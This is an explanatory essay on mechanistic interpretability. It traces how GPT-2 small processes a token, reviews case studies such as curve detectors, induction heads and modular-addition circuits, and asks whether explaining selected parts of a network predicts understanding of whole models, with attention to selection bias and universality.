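# Does success in interpreting parts of a neural network predict understanding of the whole?

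## What would understanding a whole model require?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by the computations its internal parts perform. A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable values, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights automatically by making small corrections over many examples. Developers choose the architecture, the data and the training procedure, but they do not write the steps the finished network uses to translate a sentence or recognise a dog, and in most cases they do not know them.

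Researchers usually approach the problem part by part. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into breaking the network into simpler components, forming hypotheses about what each component does, and testing those hypotheses. The best-known early results cover only a few kinds of components and models: the first layers of image networks, the attention heads of language models, and toy models, which are small networks that researchers build or train on a simple task so that they can study them completely. Whether success on these predicts success on other components and models is an open question. Neuroscientists have faced a similar question. They had early success explaining parts of the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process input from the eyes, and then had to explain the rest of V1 and the areas beyond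 it.

### How a transformer processes a word

Nearly all current language models are transformers or close relatives. A transformer takes a text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "The capital city of France is", and we can trace its last word, "is", through the model. The model here is GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which remains a standard subject of this research.

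The model first looks up "is" in a table, the token embedding, and retrieves a list of 768 numbers. It adds a second list that encodes the word's position in the text. The result is the start of the residual stream at that position, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Every other word in the prompt has a residual stream of its own. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with an attention part followed by an MLP part, and the effect of one layer on the stream is a plain sum:

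new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

By the last layer, the residual stream equals the original embedding plus everything the attention heads and MLP layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and layers affect one another only through what they add to it.

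Attention moves information between positions. Each layer of GPT-2 small has 12 attention heads working in parallel. A head multiplies the stream at "is" by one weight matrix to produce a query, a list of 64 numbers, and multiplies the stream at each position up to and including "is" by two other matrices to produce a key and a value. It then takes the dot product of the query with every key, divides by 8 (the square root of 64), and converts the scores into fractions that add up to one. The head sums the values, weighted by these fractions, so if "France" receives 0.9, its value makes up most of the sum. A fourth matrix, the output matrix, turns the sum back into 768 numbers, which the head adds to the stream at "is". Elhage and colleagues separately analyse the query and key matrices, which determine where the head copies from, and the value and output matrices, which determine what it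 copies.

The MLP layer processes each position separately. It has 3,072 neurons, and each one computes a weighted sum of the 768 numbers in the stream. A function then converts this sum into the neuron's activation, leaving positive sums almost unchanged and shrinking most negative ones towards zero. Each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the stream, scaled by its activation. In an idealised case, one neuron would respond to "capital" and "France" together and add a vector that favours "Paris". After the twelfth layer, the model compares the final stream at "is" with each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary and converts the resulting scores, or logits, into probabilities.

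A convolutional image network, the type used in the early vision studies, instead slides small grids of weights across a picture, so each neuron responds to a pattern, such as an edge or a curve, at a particular place. It has no attention heads and usually outputs a label for the whole picture.

### The basic concepts

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, either in a single neuron or as a direction in activation space, the space of all values a set of activations can take. In an example from Rai and colleagues, the features for the word "dog" might include "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". A circuit is a set of components and connections that researchers credit with one behaviour. The standard example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated text. Suppose a passage contains "Mr Dursley", which the model splits into "Mr", "D", "urs" and "ley", and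 later reaches "Mr D". A head in an early layer has recorded, at the position of "urs", that the previous token was "D". A head in a later layer, the induction head, matches that record to the current "D" and raises the probability of "urs".

Researchers test such a claim by intervening on the model. In an ablation, they remove or replace a component's activity and see how the output changes. If they set the induction head's output to zero and the model no longer completes "Mr D" with "urs", the head was necessary. In activation patching, they record every activation on one prompt, such as the one about France, and copy one component's activation into a run on another, such as "The capital city of Italy is". A shift from "Rome" towards "Paris" indicates that the component carries information about the country. Patching from France into Italy tests whether the component is sufficient, to some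 degree, to restore the behaviour, while patching from Italy into France tests whether it is necessary.

The result of an ablation depends on what replaces the component's output. A component may never output zeros in ordinary use, so a zero ablation can disrupt later layers simply because the input is unlike any they normally receive. Using an average over many inputs is safer, but the average may also be a value the component never produces. For example, if its normal activations lie around a circle, their average lies at the centre. Rai and colleagues describe using the component's output from another real prompt as the remedy.

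A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. One hypothesis, superposition, is that this happens because the network stores more features than it has neurons or dimensions by letting them overlap. A residual stream of 768 dimensions could hold several thousand features, each with its own direction that slightly overlaps the others, provided that only a few were present in any one text. Researchers have produced superposition in toy models. In real models, the residual stream is an obvious place to expect it, since all 36,864 neurons of GPT-2 small communicate through just 768 dimensions.

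### Where the weights lie

GPT-2 small's parameter count follows from its architecture. In each layer, attention uses four matrices, for queries, keys, values and outputs, each 768 by 768 when the twelve heads are placed side by side. The MLP uses two matrices of 768 by 3,072, each four times as large as an attention matrix. An online calculator, the *GPT-2 Parameter Counter*, gives a total of 124,439,808 parameters.

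| Part of GPT-2 small | Weights per layer | Weights in all | Share of total | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 4 × 768² (2.4 million) | 28.3 million | 23% | 144 heads |
| MLP layers | 8 × 768² (4.7 million) | 56.7 million | 46% | 36,864 neurons |
| Token embedding | none | 38.6 million | 31% | 50,257 tokens |
| Position embedding and normalisation | about 3,000 | 0.8 million | under 1% | |

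The embedding takes up an unusually large share because the model is small. Within the layers, the MLPs hold two thirds of the weights. Elhage and colleagues, who studied only attention, concluded from that ratio that researchers can understand less than the remaining third of a model without understanding the MLPs, because many attention heads interact with MLP layers.

Heads are also much larger than neurons. One head has 196,608 weights, 128 times as many as the 1,536 in one neuron. A researcher who fully explained one head would have accounted for about 0.2% of the weights in the layers, compared with roughly 0.002% for one neuron.

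Newer designs shift the share of parameters further towards the MLPs. In grouped-query attention, for example, several query heads share one set of keys and values. *On-Device Fine-Tuning via Backprop-Free Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) gives the attention parameter count for a layer of width D with H query heads and K key-value heads as 2D²(1 + K/H), which equals the usual 4D² when there is no sharing. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) reports eight query heads per key-value head in Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B. At that ratio, the attention count falls to 2.25D², while a standard MLP stays at 8D².

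Mixture-of-experts designs have a larger effect. They replace the single MLP in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), this is the main way production systems add capacity without a matching rise in computation per token. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the MLPs hold 114.7 billion of gpt-oss-120b's 116.8 billion weights, or 98%, while attention holds 0.96 billion. Because the router selects only 4 of 128 experts in each layer, the model uses about 5.1 billion weights to process each token. An explanation of every attention head would therefore cover less than 1% of the weights the model stores, but nearly a fifth of those it uses on a given token.

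The largest open models of late 2026 also use only a small fraction of their weights on each token. The *LLM Architecture Gallery*, an online catalogue of published designs, lists Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 3.7% of them on each token, and a model from the French company Mistral, which has a trillion and uses 5.2%.

All these counts are based on heads and neurons, which may not be the natural parts of a network. Sharkey and colleagues point out that heads, like neurons, can be polysemantic, that whole layers seem too coarse a unit, and that some representations may span several layers. If the true parts are features in superposition, nobody yet has a reliable count of them, so researchers have no agreed total for calculating what share they have explained.

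### Describing, predicting and rebuilding

Researchers also haven't settled how much an explanation must cover. As of April 2026, the field had no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description, according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026). *Mechanistic?* (2024), which examines how researchers use the word, gives a narrow technical definition that requires only causal mechanisms explaining all or part of the path from input to output. It also gives a stricter definition that requires a complete causal pathway from input to output. Much of the early work on circuits would meet the narrow definition but not the stricter one, at least as an account of a whole model.

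The induction head can illustrate three different things that people mean by understanding. The weakest is description, where a researcher looks at the head on some passages and reports that it attends to whatever followed the current token the last time that token appeared. The report may be accurate, but it may hold only for the passages the researcher chose.

Predicting a network's behaviour on new inputs is a stricter test of understanding. Elhage and colleagues reasoned that if their account of induction heads was right, the heads should also work on random strings of tokens repeated several times, where ordinary knowledge of English could not help. They tested this on a two-layer model, and the heads behaved as expected. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding largely as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or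 to reach other practical goals such as better control.

In the most demanding sense, understanding a mechanism means being able to rebuild it. A researcher would write the head's rule as a short program, replace the head with it, and find that the model performs as well as before. Both Elhage and colleagues and Rai and colleagues express this ambition when they compare interpreting a network to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

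Having one of these abilities does not guarantee having the others. Anyone who has used a language model can predict that it will answer "Paris" without knowing anything about its internals, so good prediction of behaviour alone is not evidence of mechanistic understanding. A copy of the weights reproduces the model perfectly but explains nothing, because it compresses nothing. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) argues that good explanations compress observations by exploiting their regularities, and that mechanistic explanations should also be open to refutation. The companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), also links explanation to compression and to understanding that generalises.

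This requirement is hard to meet for a whole model. The explanation must be far shorter than the weights, yet replacing the model with it must reduce performance only slightly, as measured by one of the several scores researchers have devised. It is unclear how short such an explanation could be. Some of what a model learns consists of rules, which compress well, but some is closer to a list. For example, Elhage and colleagues mention that "Obama" often follows "Barack", which can't be derived from general principles of grammar. If a large part of a model consists of such facts, a complete account of it would be long however good the methods were. A reasonable aim might then be to understand how the model stores and retrieves facts without writing all of them down.

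### From parts to the whole

An argument from early successes to understanding a whole model involves three separate inferences: from the parts researchers have studied to the parts they have not, from small models to large ones, and from individual parts to how those parts work together. Any of these can fail while the others hold. Researchers might explain every component of GPT-2 small and find the results useless for a model a thousand times larger. Or they might find the same attention heads in every model, large or small, and still not understand the MLPs.

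Whether success in interpreting some parts of a network predicts success with the rest depends on how researchers chose those parts. Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of their models partly to simplify the mathematics and partly because, by their own account, they had had much less success in understanding them. Their success with the remaining components is therefore weak evidence about MLP layers. Researchers would get better evidence by sampling components at random from every type and depth and reporting failures as well as successes. If they could explain 80 of 100 neurons drawn at random from a model, they could infer that the same methods would explain between 71% and 87% of all its neurons. They could not infer this if they had picked the neurons because they looked promising.

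Whether findings carry over from small models to large ones depends on universality, the extent to which similar features and circuits form in different networks. Rai and colleagues note that many studies used only toy or small models, and that without universality researchers would have to start again on each new model and task. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that the field lacks principles for deciding when such a transfer is justified, and that it is unclear what makes two circuits in different models "the same". They might perform the same function, sit at a similar depth, appear at the same stage of training, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy similar regions of weight space. A claim can carry over in some of these respects but not others.

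Trott tested this on a very simple component, the head that attends to the immediately preceding token. The test used Pythia, a family of open research models, at four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random starting points per size. Strong attention to the previous token emerged at almost the same point in training across the runs, after about a thousand steps (roughly two billion tokens), though it emerged earlier and became stronger in the larger models. The locations of the heads were much less consistent. These results are encouraging for transfer, but only within limits, because previous-token heads are about as simple and generally useful as a component can be, the largest model tested is tiny by current standards, and Trott measured where the heads attend, which does not establish what they do.

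Stronger support would come if researchers made a prediction from small models and tested it, unchanged, on a much larger one, preferably for a behaviour that small models perform badly. The prediction would also have to hold across different designs, because large models can differ from small ones in more than size. Most of the attention layers in Kimi K3.1 Pro use a variant that GPT-2 does not have. GLM-5.4, also in the *LLM Architecture Gallery*, runs 28 of its layers twice on each token, so a single component takes part in two stages of the computation.

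A correct account of each component may not give a correct account of the whole model, because components work together. If two heads do the same job, a researcher who ablates them one at a time will see no change and conclude that neither matters, even though removing both destroys the behaviour. One head can also operate on what an earlier head has moved, and the pair then acts as a new unit, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small allow 9,504 such pairs across different layers and 380,160 chains of three. Most of these probably do very little individually, but Elhage and colleagues saw that they might still matter in aggregate, so they devised an ablation that removes all chains of a given length at once. In a two-layer model without MLPs, the chains contributed little, though the researchers suspected that larger models would use them more.

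To learn how components work together, researchers have to test many of them at once. They can ablate components in groups as well as individually, and check whether the effects match what their account of the parts implies. They can also run a proposed circuit with the rest of the model disabled and measure its faithfulness, meaning how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour, on inputs not used to find the circuit. The equivalent test for a whole model would be to replace every component with its explanation at the same time. Small errors that go unnoticed in a single head could then accumulate from layer to layer, and explanations that looked adequate for each part might still produce a model that does not work.

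## Did early research concentrate on the easiest parts?

Early researchers mostly studied parts they expected to be able to explain, and they often gave this as a reason. The best-documented case is the Circuits thread, a series of short articles that a group centred on OpenAI published in the online journal *Distill* in 2020 and 2021. The group set out to explain InceptionV1, a Google network of about 10,000 neurons that names the main object in a photograph. The series began with the first five layers, where a researcher can trace a neuron back to the pixels in a few steps and has only 1,056 neurons to sort through.

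### Why the Circuits thread studied curves

In *Zoom In*, the opening essay of the series, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argued that a typical neuron is understandable if researchers study it closely enough. Many other researchers doubted this. Almost everyone accepted that the first layer of an image network contains edge detectors, but they agreed much less about neurons that seemed to detect ears, cars or faces, and some thought networks relied mainly on texture. Curve detectors were less widely accepted than edge detectors but more widely accepted than these neurons.

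*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) studied something close to the easiest case that was still in dispute. The paper gives practical reasons for studying curve detectors. Curves are a small step up from edges, artificial curves are easy to draw, and the neurons are only a few layers from the input. Edge detectors in the first layer would have been even easier to study, but explaining them would not have persuaded sceptics. The paper also points out that detecting curves in natural photographs was a difficult and arguably unsolved problem in classical computer vision.

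### How the researchers tested the curve detectors

In mid-2018, Olah noticed that several neurons responded to the same kind of curve at different orientations. The study focused on ten of these neurons in the fifth layer, which respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. The researchers understood the basics at first glance and expected to finish in a week, but the work took months.

One test, feature visualisation, repeatedly adjusts an image's pixels to raise a neuron's activation, producing the image that activates the neuron most strongly. For these neurons the result was always a curve, even when the procedure rewarded varied images. A neuron that responded about equally to curves and to fur, for example, should have produced both. The test is also causal, since the procedure adds only what makes the neuron fire more. However, it shows only what activates a neuron most strongly,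 and the neuron might respond weakly to something unrelated.

To study the weaker responses, the group looked closely at neuron 379, which fires on about 11% of the image patches it processes. Many of the patches that activated it most showed clocks, so it could have been a clock detector. To check this, the researchers calculated the exact contribution of each neuron in the previous layer by multiplying its activation by its weight into neuron 379. The contributions came from the curved outlines.

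Cammarata then labelled more than 800 patches by hand without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded to them. The labels were "curve", "imperfect curve", "unrelated" and "opposing curve", meaning a curve more than 45 degrees off the neuron's orientation. The sample contained a fixed number of patches from each band of activation, and the labels matched the bands well. Patches that activated the neuron strongly nearly always showed a curve.

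The results were less clear once the researchers took account of how often each level of activation occurs. Strong activations are so rare that, when the results were scaled up to the whole dataset, most patches labelled "curve" activated the neuron weakly or not at all. Cammarata and colleagues attributed this at least partly to labelling errors. If a labeller wrongly saw a curve in 1% of a million patches that barely activate the neuron, those 10,000 errors would far outnumber 1,000 genuine curves. The researchers therefore measured each label's share of the neuron's total activation, and found that curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55%. Many of the remaining patches contained faint curves that the labeller had missed, though this is based on the researchers' own reading of the visualisations.

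Curves in photographs don't come with measurements, so the group also drew artificial curves and varied their radius, orientation and colour. Some of these drawings raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. Colour made little difference. Sharp angles had a weaker effect, which grew as the researchers rounded them off. When they rotated a photograph, one neuron's activation faded as the next one's rose, so together the neurons covered nearly every orientation. The neurons were also fragile, because barely visible changes to a drawn curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

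The remaining evidence came from the weights. Each curve detector takes input from smaller curve detectors in the previous layer through a five-by-five grid of weights. Olah and colleagues describe the positive weights as lying along a curve when the two neurons have similar orientations, and the weights as negative when the orientations are opposed. The neuron thus adds up evidence for short pieces of curve at each point along a longer one. Neurons in the next layer combine its output into circles and spirals. The researchers did not understand the role of many smaller weights.

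Finally, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the detectors in *Curve Circuits* by setting every weight of a small network by hand to follow this algorithm. On drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations, the hand-built neurons responded approximately as the original ones did. The researchers had now described one family of neurons, predicted its behavior, and built a working but approximate replacement.

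Even critics of the field accept that this work was thorough. But ten neurons are 0.1% of InceptionV1, and if each group of ten took three months, the whole network would take 250 years. Cammarata and colleagues did not think this was a serious obstacle, because in their experience researchers can usually see the main function of a neuron family at a glance. They may be right, but in this case it took months of tests to confirm the first impression, and nobody knows how often the same tests would confirm first impressions of other neurons.

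The original set of curve detectors was also incomplete. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few learned features, to the same early layers. It found additional curve detectors that filled gaps between the original orientations. At least some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable contributed to the features it recovered. The original study had therefore selected cases twice, first by choosing curves and then by including only the curve detectors visible as single neurons.

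Polysemantic neurons were an obstacle for this approach from the start. Olah and colleagues explain that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships, which a researcher cannot examine separately. Their essay includes harder examples than curves, such as neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other, and a dog-head detector from a later layer, but the researchers picked these as illustrations. They acknowledged that they focused on "tiny subgraphs" of the network because rigorous study was feasible there, and that they could therefore say much less about the model's overall behaviour.

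### Why the first transformer study left out MLP layers

Elhage and colleagues, again including Olah, took a similar approach to language models in 2021. They studied transformers with at most two attention layers and no MLPs, while GPT-3 had 96 attention layers and 96 MLP layers. They thought it most productive to start with the simplest possible models and work upwards. Attention heads were also the part of a transformer with no counterpart in image networks, so studying them required new methods in any case.

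Removing the MLPs made the mathematics much simpler. In a one-layer model with only attention, the scores for the next token are a plain sum:

scores = effect of the current token + effect of head 1 + effect of head 2 + …

Once the attention fractions are fixed, the effect of each head is a product of matrices. The researchers could multiply these matrices to get a table of how much attending to each token raises or lowers the score of every possible next token. They could then study each term on its own.

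An MLP layer makes the effects of attention heads depend on each other, so researchers cannot analyse the heads one by one and add up the results. This is because a neuron's response to a sum of inputs can differ from the sum of its responses to each input. For example, a simplified neuron might pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones. If one head contributes 3 to its input and another contributes −2, the neuron outputs 1, but its responses to the two heads taken separately would add up to 3.

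The group also left out MLP layers because they had had little success with them, and they called the omission "a major weakness of our work". They still expected the results to be useful, since some important circuits in full-sized models seemed to run mainly through attention heads.

Researchers studied neurons in image networks, but the leading group working on language models set neurons aside and studied attention heads. These choices have little in common except that the methods of the time worked on the chosen component. Later work often made the same kind of choice. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) examined how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The explanation consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads (18%) and includes none of its MLP layers.

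### The streetlight criticism

Critics inside AI safety research have compared this pattern to the streetlight effect. The name comes from an old joke about a man who dropped his keys somewhere else but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there.

Critics also object when a paper presents an attractive circuit without reporting how many others the researchers examined. A network contains so many possible subnetworks that a researcher who inspects enough of them will find some that look meaningful by chance. The fifth layer of InceptionV1, for example, has 480 neurons, which can form about 18 million groups of three. If only one group in 100,000 looked meaningful by chance, there would still be about 180 of them. The objection is reasonable when a circuit is supported only by a few suggestive pictures, but it is weak against the curve detectors, because a coincidence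 would be unlikely to pass so many different tests.

Critics also object to the choice of tasks. Researchers have often studied behaviours whose algorithm a person can easily guess, such as copying repeated text or adding numbers. But engineers train neural networks mostly for problems that nobody knows how to solve with a hand-written program. If the hard part of interpreting a network is finding a good hypothesis, tasks with obvious solutions remove the main difficulty. They also make it harder to see how much human effort the method needs, since an expert can supply the hypothesis quickly. If the field rewards its best examples, researchers may develop methods that are good only at producing such examples.

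Some of this concern comes from people who work in the field or are sympathetic to it. *Interpretability in the Wild* says that most earlier work either explains simple behaviours in small models or describes complicated behaviours in larger ones "with broad strokes". *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defends the field but recommends working on problems that matter in themselves, not only on toy problems meant to demonstrate a method. Sharkey and colleagues, many of whom work on interpretability at the leading AI companies, judged in 2025 that the field was still far from its goals.

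No one appears to have counted the models, tasks and components studied in published papers, along with the attempts that failed. The claim that researchers concentrated on easy parts therefore rests mainly on the best-known papers and the reasons their authors gave. This is good evidence about those papers but weaker evidence about the field as a whole.

### How selection distorts a success rate

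The choice of components can greatly affect a method's success rate. Suppose a network has 1,000 components and a method can explain 200 of them. Researchers pick 20 that look promising and explain 18, a success rate of 90%. With 20 components chosen at random, they would expect to explain about four, and they would explain 18 or more less than once in a billion attempts. The high rate therefore reflects the researchers' skill at choosing components.

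An outsider who doesn't know how the researchers chose which components to study can conclude only that the method works on at least 18 components and fails on at least two. The total number of explainable components could be anywhere from 18 to 998.

If researchers start with the components that look promising, the remaining ones are less likely than average to be explainable. Suppose that a method can explain 200 of a network's 1,000 components, and that researchers try it on the 150 that look promising and explain 135. The other 65 explainable components are among the 850 they passed over, so the method would work on about 8% of those, compared with 20% of all the components.

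| How researchers choose 20 components | Expected number explained | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| From the 150 that look promising | 18 | 90% |
| At random from all 1,000 | 4 | 20% |
| At random from the 850 passed over | 1 or 2 | 8% |

If the researchers keep choosing components the same way, they will keep succeeding nine times out of ten until they run out of promising ones, and then their success rate will fall to 8%. They could not predict this drop from their earlier results. The number of explained components could rise from 18 to 135 over several years, which would look like steady progress even if the method had not improved.

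The researchers could correct for this with fairly little extra work by recording which components looked promising before they started, then testing a random 20 from each group. If they explained 18 of the promising ones and two of the others, they would estimate that the method works on 90% of the 150 promising components and 10% of the other 850, or 220 in all, which is close to the true figure of 200. They could still spend most of their time on the promising components.

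### When it makes sense to start with easy cases

The usual reply to the streetlight criticism is that most sciences start with tractable cases. Gregor Mendel worked out the rules of inheritance by studying pea plant traits with two distinct forms, such as round or wrinkled seeds. Most human traits lack such distinct forms. Height, for example, varies continuously. Geneticists later showed that many genes, each obeying Mendel's rules, could together produce continuous variation, so the principle found in the easy cases also applied to the hard ones.

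*The Pea the Mouse and the LLM* makes a similar argument for small neural networks. If researchers train a small network to compute a known logical formula, they can check whether it has learned the formula's structure or found a shortcut, and whether the same mechanism appears when they retrain it. The essay acknowledges that some mechanisms may appear only in large models, but argues that researchers first need a setting in which they can learn what a successful explanation looks like. The curve detectors served this purpose too, since the tests Olah and colleagues applied to them are not specific to curves.

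However, a method that works on one problem may fail on another governed by the same principles. Newton's laws apply to two bodies and to three. Physicists have a simple general formula for the orbits of two bodies but no comparable one for three, so they generally have to compute the motion of three bodies step by step. Success with two bodies showed that the laws were right, but it was a poor guide to how hard the three-body problem would be.

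Success on easy components is therefore a good reason for optimism if easy and hard components work on the same principles and the method depends only on those principles. It is also a good reason if researchers keep improving their tools and can explain components they previously could not. To show this improvement, they would need to return to a fixed random sample, or to specific earlier failures, and do better than before. A rising total of explained components is not enough, as the constructed example showed.

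Some evidence suggests that the tools are improving. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* used sparse autoencoders to extract interpretable features from neurons on which the Circuits researchers had made no progress. The example is modest, because the neurons were still in the early layers and many of the new features were curves, but it is the right kind of comparison because the newer method succeeded on the same network where earlier work had failed.

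Olah also believed that more capable networks tend to have clearer concepts, and that this trend would continue up to roughly human-level performance, according to *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, another researcher's account of conversations with him. InceptionV1, for example, seemed easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker image network. If so, research that began with early, imperfect models began with some of the harder cases. But *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* compared a range of image networks using experiments on human perception, and found that neither larger models nor larger datasets made networks easier to interpret.

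In 2021, researchers had little reason for optimism about interpreting the MLP layers of language models. The method that had worked on attention heads relied on adding up separate effects, which is not possible in an MLP. Elhage and colleagues thought the clearest way forward was to find individual interpretable neurons, as the Circuits thread had done in image models, but they had found few.

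## Are the smallest models fully understood, and do their lessons carry over?

In a small enough network, researchers can try to explain every part, including the MLP neurons, rather than picking promising components. The best-known attempt concerns modular addition, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that 8 + 6 = 2 on a twelve-hour dial. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with about 226,000 weights to add numbers from 0 to 112, wrapping around at 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised those pairs and only much later began to answer the others correctly, a delayed improvement called grokking.

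### Addition with sines and cosines

The trained network represents each number as a point on a circle and adds two numbers by combining their angles. For a frequency k, it turns the number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. The attention and MLP layers then compute

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The last matrices use these two values to give every candidate answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c equals a + b. Sums of 113 or more need no separate step, because adding 113 to a number turns its angle through a whole number of circles and leaves the score unchanged.

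One frequency would separate the candidates poorly. At k = 14, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the correct answer's 1. The network therefore adds up the results from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the answer off by 8 would score about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues found that 433 of the network's 512 MLP neurons (85%) closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. When they tested the account by replacing those neurons with the formulas, the network's loss, a measure of its error, rose by only 3%, and its accuracy did not change. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. The account also helped explain grokking. The circuit formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training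 data, while performance on new pairs stayed poor. However, the researchers could not predict when the improvement would come.

This account is far more complete than the one of the curve detectors, because it covers the path from input to output and most of the neurons on it. But it took a lot of manual work on a task with a single circuit, and the researchers knew the relevant mathematics.

### Similar networks, different algorithms

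Other networks trained on the same task can work differently. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared two small transformers trained to add numbers modulo 59. The standard one used the method above, which the paper calls the Clock algorithm. The Clock has to multiply values that depend on the two inputs, which adjustable attention can do. The researchers fixed the other network's attention to weight all positions equally, and without adjustable attention it used a different algorithm, called the Pizza.

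The Pizza also places numbers on a circle, but it then takes the midpoint between the two inputs. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is closest to. This requires only absolute values, which MLP neurons compute easily. The score for each candidate becomes

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

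The first factor depends on how far apart the inputs are, not on their sum. It approaches zero when the inputs lie on opposite sides of the circle. On a twelve-hour dial, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the exact centre, and so do 2 and 8, although the two pairs have different sums. The network compensates by using several circles with different spacings.

The researchers used that extra factor to tell the algorithms apart. When they isolated single circles in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the network's scores and the Clock formula 75%. They also trained many networks with attention strengths between the two extremes and found a sharp transition from one algorithm to the other. Wider networks used the Clock only at higher attention strengths.

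Many of the networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer networks had clearly circular representations, and the share fell to between 6% and 12% for networks with two to four layers. These figures are not estimates of how often ordinary transformers use circles, because the researchers varied the attention strength over its whole range and set a strict threshold for calling a representation circular. Although all the networks compared had learned the task perfectly, a researcher who had explained one could not have assumed that the explanation applied to another.

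The circles do appear in some quite different settings. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise, to add numbers shown as images. In the simplest version of the task, with one fixed image per number, the model also used periodic features and trigonometric identities.

Modular multiplication had looked much harder to interpret, since networks trained on it seemed to use nearly all frequencies at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that this impression came from the choice of mathematical tool. When the modulus is prime, every number except zero is a power of one fixed number, and multiplying two powers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. When the researchers analysed the network in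 terms of exponents, they again found that it used a few frequencies and that its neurons grouped neatly by frequency. A network that looks incomprehensible may only need a better description. But mathematicians had known the right description for centuries, and researchers may find it harder to come up with one for tasks that have no such theory.

### Rival accounts of group operations

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set whose elements combine according to certain rules. Another is the set of ways to shuffle five cards, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) used such groups to test whether different networks learn the same mechanism. It extended the circle idea by proposing that networks represent each element as a matrix and combine two elements by multiplying their matrices. Rotations of a circle are the simplest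 case.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) disagreed in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, arguing that networks trained on shuffles rely on subgroups, for example by distinguishing the shuffles that send a given card to a given place. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that earlier work had found no similarities across group tasks, and that even on modular addition, networks with only an MLP used many more frequencies than transformers did. It proposes a more abstract algorithm that the different circuits share. Whether this counts as one mechanism depends on how much detail the explanation should capture.

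### Proofs as a test of explanations

When two explanations both fit the data, a stricter test can show what each leaves out. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed such a test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They took small transformers trained to output the largest number in a short list, and used explanations of how the models work to prove a lower bound on their accuracy.

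Running a model on every possible input proves how accurate it is, but the proof is long. For lists of four numbers with 64 possible values each, it takes 16.8 million runs. An explanation of the model is useful if it makes the proof much shorter without making the guaranteed accuracy much lower. The researchers tried 102 proof strategies on models trained from 151 random starting points. They found that shorter proofs seemed to need more mechanistic understanding, and that more faithful understanding gave better guarantees.

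The main obstacle was the part of the weights that the explanation treats as noise. A proof has to allow for the worst possible combination of these small errors, even if they mostly cancel out in practice. These allowances add up from step to step and can make the guarantee too weak to be useful.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied the test to group operations in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*. The earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee for networks trained on shuffles of five objects. The paper's more complete explanation, the best available, guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for only 45% of these tiny networks. Verifying that guarantee took about a third of the time needed to check every input.

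### AlgZoo and the 432-parameter model

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of even smaller models, as a challenge to the field. The models have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and are trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest one that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next one it studied in depth has 432, and ARC has not fully explained it.

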